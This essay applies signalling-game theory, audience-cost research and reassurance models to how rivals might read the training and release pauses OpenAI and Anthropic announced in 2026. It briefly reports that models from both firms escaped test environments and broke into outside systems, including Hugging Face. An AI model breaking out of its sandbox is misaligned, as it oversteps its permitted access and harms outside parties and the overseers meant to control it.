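# Whether announced limits or end dates signal resolve or weakness in competition between AI developers

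## What can a rival learn from an announced limit?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models for two weeks. It said its largest planned training run would stay on hold, with no end date, while it gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended.

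An announced limit is a developer's public statement that it is pausing, delaying or restricting the training, release or use of an AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic, its main commercial competitor, both announced limits in 2026. A competitor has to work out the reason for such a limit. If the developer is in difficulty, the obvious response is to speed up, but that could be a serious mistake if the developer has run into a danger that the competitor will soon meet too.

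OpenAI's statement contained two kinds of limit. The two-week pause was date-based, meaning that it covered a stated period, while the hold on the largest run is condition-based and lasts until OpenAI is satisfied with the evidence. "Date-based" is a slightly loose label for the pause, because OpenAI reported it only once it was over and didn't say whether anyone had fixed its length in advance. The engineers may have stopped for as long as the repairs took. According to The Insider's *OpenAI announced a slowdown in AI development*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by The Guardian, the company would not say when the slowdown began or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

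### How announced limits differ

Limits also differ in when the public hears of them. On 7 August OpenAI said that it would slow work on a coming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own safety rules, first published in 2023, required that step. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks but revealed this only afterwards, Fortune (2026) reported. When a developer promises a limit beforehand, rivals can check its later conduct against the promise. A developer that reports its pauses only afterwards has made no promise it could break, and it can choose which pauses to report.

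Some limits depend on what others do. Anthropic once committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to The Next Web, under its new policy it promises only to match competitors' safety efforts. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is fully reciprocal. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. OpenAI's hold, by contrast, is unilateral and depends on conditions rather than dates. A unilateral limit is better evidence of what a developer will do alone. Under a reciprocal limit, a rival's own behaviour affects how long the limit lasts.

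Announced limits also differ in what they restrict. OpenAI's August measures mainly restricted training. In April, Anthropic restricted release, sharing its model Mythos with about 50 partner organisations because it judged the model too powerful for the public. Anthropic also restricts how its models are used, and refused to let the US military employ them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. These restrictions slow a developer in different ways, if they slow it at all. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally and train its successor, so a rival that mistakes a release limit for a halt in progress will misjudge the gap between them. Even a training pause may not affect releases for a while. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases. By 4 September, Fortune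 (2026) was already examining the published test scores of the finished GPT-6 Astra.

When a government imposes a limit, a rival can learn little from a company's compliance about what the company would have done by choice. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-US nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Anthropic itself chose to extend the ban to all users, though perhaps only because it could not sort them by nationality.

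### Four things to infer

Economists study problems of this sort as signalling games. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a basic model in which a sender knows something, called its type, that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver observes it, revises its beliefs about the type, and then acts. Sobel also allows a broader definition, which covers any setting where players infer hidden information from their opponents' actions. Under this definition, an announced limit is a signal even if the developer did not consider its rivals at all.

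A rival should draw four separate inferences from an announced limit, which the usual question of "resolve or weakness" combines into one.

One thing a rival might learn about is the sender's resolve. SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, describes resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and stresses that nobody can observe it directly. For AI developers, a slightly wider definition works better: resolve is willingness to make sacrifices to hold a position. The position needs to be named each time because a developer might be resolved to keep its safety rules or to reach the most powerful models first, and a pause bears differently on each.

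*Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer 2019), the slides for the same talk, shows capabilities and resolve as separate causes of a contest's outcome. "Weakness" can mean a lack of either. Observers find the two hard to separate, partly because they use one to judge the other. Kertzer lists capabilities among the indicators that people might use to judge resolve, along with interests, past actions and leaders' traits. He and his colleagues tested such indicators by asking members of the public to compare countries that differed in military strength, stakes, leadership and behaviour in earlier crises. They then ran experiments on 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament, whose judgements were strikingly similar to the public's. Both groups were judging states in military crises, so the result applies only by analogy to executives judging a competitor.

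It is unclear whether a pause suggests high or low capability. OpenAI said it slowed Astra because the model might be too capable, which a rival could take as a sign that OpenAI was ahead. Some online commenters took it the opposite way. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports their suspicion that "paused for safety" could become a standard cover story for training runs that go badly. Liu adds that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. The commenters' suspicion isn't evidence that OpenAI's run had failed, but rivals do face this difficulty when they interpret a pause.

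A rival may also want to know what the developer intends towards it. A developer could limit a model to protect the public, to calm competitors, or to set a standard that competitors will then have to meet. Some people interpreted the limits on Mythos in the last way. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, an industry source who dismissed Anthropic's warnings as hype worried that its voluntary programme of restricted access could become the norm for the whole sector. A developer's aims are separate from its resolve, since a company can be very determined and mean its rivals no harm. Research on international politics has neglected this distinction. The review article *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) criticises recent scholarship for concentrating on reputation for resolve and leaving out other important kinds of reputation.

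Finally, a rival may want to know about the developer's future conduct, including whether it will keep the limit and whether it will behave the same way next time. The answers depend on credibility. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in future, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the sender will uphold. Game theorists require a specific reason for that belief, which is that keeping the pledge will still be the rational choice when the time comes.

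Patell and Guest are writing about states, but two of their difficulties also apply to companies. Standard models hold the sender's type fixed, but in practice the people in charge change, and so do their aims. The stakes change too, and a company that would lose too much by breaking a promise today may find it worthwhile once a much larger prize is within reach. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, so a rival that correctly judged in 2025 that the company meant it could still have been wrong about 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change by saying it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". That explanation is consistent with the original promise having been sincere.

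### How much should a rival update?

An example with invented numbers illustrates the inference about capability. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, where trouble means its training is going badly. In a given period, sound developers announce a pause 20% of the time and troubled ones 40% of the time. The developer then announces a pause.

Out of 100 such developers, 50 are sound and 10 of those pause. The other 50 are in trouble and 20 of those pause. So 20 of the 30 pausing developers are in trouble, and the rival should raise its estimate from one half to two thirds. This is Bayes' rule:

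P(trouble | pause) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 2/3

The inference from a pause depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so 4% and 2% would have given the same answer as 40% and 20%. If sound developers were more likely to pause, perhaps because only they could withstand the delay, a pause would be evidence that the developer was sound. The conclusion also depends on the rival's starting belief. A rival that began with a 10% suspicion of trouble would end at about 18%, so two competitors can reason correctly from the same announcement and still disagree about what it shows. With the original figures, a developer that does not pause has a 43% chance of being in trouble, slightly below the rival's initial estimate.

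Now suppose there is a public safety incident, like the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If sound and troubled developers are each 80% likely to pause after such an incident, then 40 of the 50 sound developers and 40 of the 50 troubled ones pause. A rival that sees a pause is back to putting the chance of trouble at one half, the same as before the pause. Sobel calls the extreme case, in which every type sends the same signal with certainty, a pooling equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type exactly. When every type would like to pass for the best one, separation generally requires the signal to be a greater burden for some types than for others.

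The incident may itself be informative. If troubled developers suffer twice as many incidents as sound ones, a rival that started at even odds should put the probability that the developer is troubled at two thirds as soon as it hears of the break-in. It should not count the same evidence again when the developer pauses. Even if an incident makes troubled and sound developers equally likely to pause, they may pause for different lengths of time, so the length of the pause might still be a clue.

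Incidents explain the training pauses of summer 2026 fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training after their models broke into outside systems. Liu puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion and Anthropic's at more than $11.5 billion, and reports that OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion and that some of its shareholders were disappointed. If the pauses were meant to hide commercial trouble, we would expect only OpenAI, the company under more pressure, to pause. Two companies are a tiny sample, and healthy revenue does not rule out a failed training run, but this pattern gives a rival little reason to infer trouble from a pause alone.

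### Who else is listening

A rival is rarely the only audience for an announced limit, and often not the one the developer has most in mind. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay before the news became public. Investors were listening in August and September because both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. Altman's remark about upcoming releases answered customers who wanted to know whether new models would arrive on time. Staff across the industry also had views. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report carried by ARY News, mentions a petition in which more than 1,000 technology employees asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Foreign governments listen too, and may not separate a company from its country. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google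 DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

All these groups hear the same announcement, which changes what a rival can learn from it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a sender who can make any claim without penalty and whose claims nobody can verify. It shows that adding a second audience can make such claims more believable or less. In one example close to the present case, a firm's statements reach both a potential competitor and the capital market. If the firm has reason to be honest with the market and cares more about the market than about the competitor, the competitor can learn from public statements that it could not trust in private. If the firm cares more about keeping the competitor out, the market can no longer trust the public statements either.

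A developer can be honest in public even when neither audience could trust it in private. Suppose it always wants investors to think it is sound and its rival to think it is in trouble, so that the rival relaxes. If it spoke to either alone, it would say whatever suited it, and neither would believe it. Now suppose it must speak to both at once. When the developer is sound, telling the truth rather than lying gains it 3 points with investors and loses it 1 with the rival. When it is in trouble, the truth loses it 1 point with investors and gains it 3 with the rival. The truth leaves it 2 points better off in both cases, so both audiences can believe what it says.

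The balance is easy to upset. If a coming share sale raises the loss from admitting trouble to investors from 1 to 5, a troubled developer comes out 2 ahead by claiming to be sound. A sound developer would make the same claim, so the rival learns nothing from it. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation and legal penalties for misleading investors, either of which could restore some honesty. To interpret a pause, a rival therefore needs some idea of what the developer stands to lose with its other audiences. In the late summer of 2026, with two very large share sales in preparation, that was probably a great deal.

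## When is an announcement more than talk?

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Such a statement can still be informative. As Trager explains in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), Crawford and Sobel showed that cheap talk can be more precise when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer together. A developer that tells a research partner which safety test failed has little reason to mislead. It may have several reasons to mislead a competitor about why it has stopped training, since it could gain if the competitor relaxes or feels obliged to stop too.

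To persuade a rival, the developer usually has to put something at risk. The theory of how to do this grew out of nuclear deterrence. After 1945 the United States promised to defend allies around the world, and it needed its enemies to believe that it would go to war for them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the conceptual solution, which was that a state can tie its own hands so that it can't easily back out. It might do this by signing a treaty, or by stationing a small force in an ally's territory, because the deaths of those soldiers in an attack would drag their government into the war.

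Schelling also wrote about the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. A developer that binds itself to a pause does something slightly different. It gives up the ability to accelerate, which makes its restraint credible, whereas nearly all the theory and evidence below concerns threats.

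### Paying now and paying later

Few leaders can make it impossible for themselves to back down, but they can make promises in front of people who will be angry if they break them. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down gives up whatever was in dispute and also incurs an audience cost, the penalty that the public imposes for retreating after a show of determination. The penalty grows as the public confrontation continues.

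Escalation therefore gives the opponent increasing reason to think the leader will fight. It can also make a leader who would have conceded on the first day prefer war a month later, because the penalty for conceding has become so large. If both leaders reach that point before either has learned how determined the other is, they can end up fighting over something neither thought worth a war.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they later fail to follow through. They sink costs by spending something now that they can't recover whatever happens next, as when a state pays to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model nobody bluffs with either method, and leaders do better on average by tying hands, although this carries a higher risk of war. One attraction of tying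 hands is that leaders who keep their promises incur no penalty.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats tying hands as a way to make commitments and sinking costs as a way to send signals, two things scholars had often confused. A commitment changes the sender's later incentives, whereas a sunk cost only reveals something about the incentives the sender already had.

A promise binds if breaking it would be worse than keeping it. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, shows this in a small game where a leader has made a threat, met resistance and must choose between war and retreat. The leader fights only if the domestic penalty makes retreat the worse option. The same comparison applies to a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying paused for another month would do a developer 8 units of harm through lost progress. The developer will resume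 early if the resulting loss of staff and customers would do 5 units of harm, but will wait if it would do 12.

Earlier research compared how leaders fare when they back down from a threat with how they fare when they never make one. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that a threat's credibility also depends on how the political cost of backing down compares with that of fighting. They found that the penalty for backing down can be made large relative to the approval a leader loses by going to war. A rival judging whether a developer will keep to a pause should likewise compare the penalty for ending it with the cost of continuing, which probably rises as competitors catch up.

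The political scientist Kai Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in two ways. The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later, but bears tied-hands costs later and only if it breaks its word. These two differences allow four combinations, and Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. The examples in the table apply his scheme to a developer's pause.

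| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | By the time of the signal, whatever happens later | The developer and its investors | Computing capacity that has already stood idle |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the developer breaks its word | The company's reputation and the executives who gave their word | A public pledge not to resume before an outside audit |
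| Installment cost | Later, whatever the developer does | Future budgets, perhaps under new management | Several years of fees to outside inspectors |
| Reducible cost | By the time of the signal, with some of it recoverable if the developer keeps its word | The developer, most heavily if it breaks its word | A testing laboratory that is useful only if the safety work goes ahead |

Most real signals combine several of these. Quek's main illustration is an American nuclear base abroad. He cites a total of $384 million for the specialised infrastructure to store nuclear weapons at existing local airbases, and estimates that maintaining one base costs about $260 million a year. Building the infrastructure is a sunk cost, and maintaining the base is an installment cost.

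The cost of idle computing capacity divides in the same way. The weeks a developer has already lost are sunk, but it could avoid losing more by restarting tomorrow. Quek observes that a sender that can stop paying its installments may need a separate way of tying its hands before anyone believes it will pay them. An announced pause has this problem on its first day, when almost all of its cost lies in the future, so a rival that doubts the promise must also doubt that the developer will bear the cost. If a developer discloses a pause only after it is over, the whole cost is already sunk.

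Combining mechanisms can also weaken Fearon's result that leaders do not bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops both costs money and improves the odds of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at the same time. In a model that includes both effects, some leaders bluff.

Reducible costs may explain why gestures that seem to involve little sacrifice sometimes work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev got this report shortly before he wrote the letter of 26 October proposing a peaceful settlement. Preparing hospitals reduces the harm a war would do to the side that prepares them, which makes its threat to fight easier to carry out. Khrushchev also learned around then that American forces had gone on higher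 alert and that an invasion might be close, so the hospital report can be only part of the reason for his letter. A developer does something comparable if it hires safety testers before it announces the pause that the testing requires.

### When a pause separates one developer from another

To be informative, a signal must require a sacrifice that some types of sender will make and others will not, and a large sacrifice does not guarantee this.

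Suppose a rival wants to know whether a developer is committed to safety, in the sense that it values safety work for its own sake. Any developer gains 10 if the rival believes that it is committed, perhaps because the rival will then agree to common rules. A committed developer gains a further 6 from the safety work that the pause allows. A developer that carries on training gains neither. If the pause costs *c*, each type pauses when its gains exceed that cost:

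Committed: 10 + 6 − *c* > 0, so it pauses if *c* < 16

Uncommitted: 10 − *c* > 0, so it pauses if *c* < 10

Only the committed developer pauses when the cost of pausing is between 10 and 16. At 12, for instance, it gains 4 by pausing, while an uncommitted developer would lose 2. At 8, both types would gain by pausing, so the rival could not treat a pause as proof of commitment, and at 18 neither would pause.

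The width of that range comes entirely from the 6 points that only the committed developer receives. If that developer valued the safety work at 1 point, the range would shrink to between 10 and 11. A developer would then have to choose the length of its pause very precisely, and a rival that could only guess at the developer's loss from pausing would have little idea whether that loss fell inside the range.

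An uncommitted developer whose training run has already failed loses only 3 by stopping it, so pausing brings a net gain of 7 if the rival takes the pause as a sign of commitment. This developer will therefore pause too. If such developers exist, the rival can infer only that a developer that pauses is either committed or in trouble. This is one reason troubled developers might pause more often than sound ones, which the earlier example of Bayes' rule assumed without explanation.

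Failed developers can also deter committed ones from pausing. Suppose the gain of 10 shrinks in proportion to the rival's confidence that the developer is committed, so that it falls to 5 when the rival thinks commitment and trouble equally likely. A committed developer loses 12 by pausing and gets 6 back from the safety work, so it needs at least 6 from the rival's belief to make the pause worthwhile. It will therefore pause only if at least 60% of the developers that pause are committed. If there are as many failed developers as committed ones, the committed developer ends up 1 worse off by pausing, so it keeps training. Rivals would then have good reason to take any pause as a sign of trouble, and even a failed developer would gain nothing by announcing one.

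A developer committed to a pause can distinguish itself from one whose training run has failed by also pausing work that is going well. A developer loses little by stopping a broken run. It would lose much more by also stopping several healthy runs, or by holding back a finished model that customers are waiting for, and a developer in difficulty may especially need that revenue. A rival trying to tell the two apart should therefore check what else the developer has stopped.

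### How people react to costly signals

Quek tested his four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read about a territorial dispute in which one country threatens war unless the other withdraws. Quek randomly assigned each participant to one mechanism and one level of cost (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly"). In the sunk-cost version, for example, participants read that the threatening country had incurred a cost of 10 that it could not recover whether or not it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

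| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs each made the threat significantly more believable than no cost did, but high installment costs did not (p = 0.147). Low costs helped only when they were reducible. In the other three experiments, the low-cost threat scored slightly worse than the no-cost threat, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

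Participants knew that the sender could have paid more, so a low-cost signal may have seemed half-hearted. Fearon had suspected that a state which sends a small signal may reveal that it lacks the resolve for a larger one. If rivals think the same way, a token pause could fail to help a developer at all. The weak result for installment costs is also a problem for anyone announcing a long pause, since most of its costs come after the announcement.

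The apparently clear advantage of reducible costs calls for some caution. A cost of zero should mean the same thing in all four experiments, yet the scores for free threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people to the experiments at random, so the wording probably explains much of that spread. Comparing scores within an experiment, along a row of the table, is therefore safer than comparing them across experiments, down a column. The steep rise for reducible costs also starts from the lowest of the zero-cost scores.

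Costless threats also did better than a strict reading of the theory allows. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier games with real payments, a costless threat deterred 51% of players online and 56% in a laboratory at MIT. Senders with high resolve in those games were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had done so. A signal can therefore be informative without changing anyone's behaviour. The participants were members of the public and students judging threats of force, and executives who follow a competitor closely might well give more weight to costs.

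### Do audiences punish broken promises?

Tying hands works only if someone will punish the sender for backing down. This is hard to observe, because leaders who expect a severe penalty will avoid making promises that they might have to break. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, addressed this problem with experiments inside opinion surveys. In one experiment, 1,127 American adults read that a country had invaded its neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out, and the other half read that he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. The president's handling of the crisis drew disapproval from 49% of those who read about the empty threat, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22.

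Leaders must also expect the penalty for it to restrain them. In 2006 Tomz and three students put a similar scenario to members of the British parliament. Of those who read about the empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. Only 47 members took part in this experiment, so the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. The politicians were less sure that backing down was riskier for democratic leaders than for dictators. Asked who was more likely to lose power as a result, 46% chose the leader of a democracy and 32% chose a dictator, partly because a dictator cannot share the blame.

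The reason for the public's anger also matters. Tomz found preliminary evidence that people worry about their country's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports later research in which people cared more about whether the leader seemed competent. A developer might escape blame more easily if competence is the main concern, since an executive who lifts a pause for a good reason can look competent.

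Historical evidence supports the theory much less. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 and found that audience costs rarely played a significant part. They found no clear case where the public had opposed military action beforehand and then punished the leader for failing to carry out a threat. They argue that people care far more about the policy itself and national honour than about whether a leader's deeds match his words. They attribute Tomz's results to the use of a survey, which draws people's attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not.

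Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to bind them. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to do almost anything. Even a leader who has made a clear threat can say that circumstances have changed. They cite a survey experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically once the president could point to new information.

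AI developers can easily back out of a commitment by relying on its vague wording or by pointing to new information. A promise to pause "until it is safe" specifies no test that anyone could fail, and the field moves so fast that there is always new information. Anthropic cited changed circumstances when it dropped its pause commitment, saying that competitors were racing ahead.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen crises between great powers. He found hardly any in which audience costs had mattered much. He argued that leaders avoid binding themselves in public to stay flexible, and that when they do commit publicly, their opponents take little notice.

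Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that these two claims are hard to reconcile. Leaders would have no reason to avoid public promises that did not bind them, and it would be odd for opponents to ignore promises that did. The reply is good but not decisive, because Slantchev accepts that leaders may also avoid public threats for fear of provoking the other side. He also draws support from Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign minister Kiderlen stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it settled for what looked like a humiliating defeat.

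Both camps also cite as evidence the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a stand-off between Britain and France on the Upper Nile. Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence, after which he could hardly make even small concessions. Slantchev sees this as a public commitment constraining a leader, whether or not Salisbury intended it. Snyder and Borghard object that the public and much of the cabinet were demanding a hard line before Salisbury published anything. Fashoda probably can't settle the matter, because a hawkish public and a public commitment would both have discouraged Salisbury from making concessions.

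Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that archives could settle the question either. A leader who plans to use public anger as a bargaining tool has good reason not to write that down, so the absence of documents proves little. But they do not defend the theory, and they suspect that most people know too little about foreign policy to punish anyone. Later statistical work is more favourable to it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimate that larger audience costs would lead to more peace, partly by discouraging opponents from starting disputes. They also find that a free press helps determine how large those costs are.

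Audience costs probably exist, but they seem substantial mainly when the promise is clear, when people will hear that the leader has broken it, and when they wanted the promised policy. The last condition is a serious one for AI developers because their audiences may want different things. Employees who have called for a slowdown might resign if their company resumed training early, but investors who never wanted the pause might be delighted, and the share price could rise when it ended. A rival therefore needs to know which group can hurt the developer more before relying on the developer's pledge. Employees and investors are at least likely to be better informed about their company than voters are about foreign policy.

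### One signal, several readers

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies Quek's scheme to AI. It classes a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and heavy spending on testing facilities as a sunk cost. Continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres are installment costs. Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, is a reducible cost. The brief examines three cases: military AI, democratic governments' attempts to build their values into the technology, and private companies' release of large language models.

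The brief is more useful as a list of available signals than as a test of which ones work. It defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by failing to follow through. That definition fits tying hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it follows through. The brief also counts licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs. Like other government-imposed limits, these requirements reveal little about the companies that comply, though they may reveal something about the government.

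Imbrie, Daniels and Toner are more persuasive about what happens when several audiences read the same signal. When the United States promotes "democratic AI", it sends a strong message about its values. It also risks a breach with partners who do not share them and invites accusations of hypocrisy, so the signal may hurt the United States more than Washington intended. When a company sends the signal, the audience may misjudge the sacrifice, because companies may not weigh losses as governments do. A foreign ministry might see a great sacrifice in a pause that the company regards as routine engineering, or overlook a pause that hurt the company badly.

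They recommend that officials rehearse such signals with allies and competitors, in simulated crises and in focused talks, so that each side learns what the other means by them. They also think commitments on AI are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. If a developer pauses for safety while its government promises to win the AI race, a foreign rival has to decide whether the pause or the promise better predicts what that country's laboratories will do next.

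## Can one pause show both restraint and a lack of resolve?

A state that makes a threat wants to look determined, but a developer that pauses may instead want its rivals to decide that they can tolerate it and stop racing. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, treats these as two kinds of signalling. In coercive bargaining, each of two competing states tries to convince the other that it would fight for what is at stake. In reassurance, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with another's, so that the other will not take costly steps against it.

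States are tempted to exaggerate how much they want, and how badly, when they are in a bargaining contest, but to play down whatever the other side would object to when they need to reassure it.

OpenAI's August pause can be read as restraint or as a lack of resolve. Axios' headline, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), implies that OpenAI lost a contest of nerves. Four days earlier, Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), presents the company's restraint as something for others to copy. He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

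According to Yoder, a state has reason to reassure another only if the other is unsure of its goals. Those possible goals must also not be too far apart, because a very greedy state would rather take what it wants now. Finally, the other state must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the first. All these conditions could hold between AI developers. A company that distrusts a competitor can train faster, lobby for rules that bind the competitor or hire away its researchers. A developer would gain nothing by reassuring a rival that could do none of these things.

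### Would the rival match the pause or exploit it?

Reassurance helps only if a rival that trusts the developer would cooperate in return. Yoder describes the uncertainty with two standard games. In a stag hunt, each side most wants both to cooperate, while in a prisoner's dilemma, each most wants to refuse to cooperate while the other cooperates. The payoffs in the tables below are invented, with the developer's listed first.

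Stag hunt:

| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer trains | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Developer trains | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The games differ only in what a company gets by training while the other pauses, which is 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. If both pause, each gets 4. A rival that trusts the pause will therefore pause too in the stag hunt but keep training in the prisoner's dilemma.

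In the stag hunt, the rival's best choice depends on the probability *q* it assigns to the developer keeping the pause. Pausing gives the rival 4*q* on average, and training gives it 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pausing is better only if *q* is above two thirds, so a developer in this game should make its promise as credible as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival trains whatever it believes, so a binding promise to pause only guarantees the rival a payoff of 5.

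*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work) are wrong to treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that winning may be worth less than they suppose, that haste increases various risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A developer that pauses first cannot be sure whether its rival thinks they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

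### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Yoder argues that reassurances are generally harder to believe than threats, partly because power shifts over time. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because open hostility would provoke opposition too early. In the early 2000s, American observers saw China cooperating with American-led institutions, but a hostile China might have done the same to protect its growth. Rising power makes threats easier to believe, because a state that would fight for something today will be even more willing once it is stronger, while one that would rather not fight has good reason to back down and wait.

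AI developers expect large shifts in power. Pachocki thinks progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He writes that OpenAI is working towards this because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A developer that pauses before reaching that point might behave differently once it gets there. By the same reasoning, a pause by a developer with a comfortable lead is more informative than one by a developer that is behind and needs its rivals' goodwill.

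Reassurance can also hurt those who mean it. A state that means its threat loses nothing by tying its hands, so it can stake a great deal on carrying the threat out. But a peaceful state that disarms becomes easier to attack, including by countries outside the dispute. Honest states may therefore offer only small gestures, which dishonest ones can copy. OpenAI had a similar problem, since a pause that reassured Anthropic would also help Google, Meta and any other company that kept training.

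Outsiders cannot easily judge how much OpenAI gave up. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. Even $15 million is less than 0.25% of OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, so any large developer could afford to match that spending. The delay to research probably cost more, but OpenAI gave no figure for it.

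Unlike disarmament, a pause gives the developer time for repairs, which can offset part of the cost of pausing. In Yoder's account, such reducible costs are more typical of threats. But any developer with a leaky test environment gains by fixing it, whatever its intentions, so repairs alone do little to distinguish a well-meaning developer.

A developer also can't count on its audiences to hold it to a reassuring promise. Yoder argues that hawkish voters, who are common, will rarely punish a leader for taking back a concession to an adversary. The experimental evidence is mixed. Yoder cites a failed attempt by Takei and Paolino to replicate two studies that had found such a penalty. Patell and Guest cite a later survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

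Even when a cooperative act requires a clear sacrifice, the receiver may not know which issue motivated it. Yoder's main example is an uncooperative act, China's push for control of the South China Sea. China might want natural resources, regional military power or control over shipping, or see the islands as part of its national identity. Some of these motives should worry the United States more than others, and if China had hostile aims, it would claim the harmless motives. An actor that cooperates is tempted to claim that it did so because of the issue the receiver cares about most.

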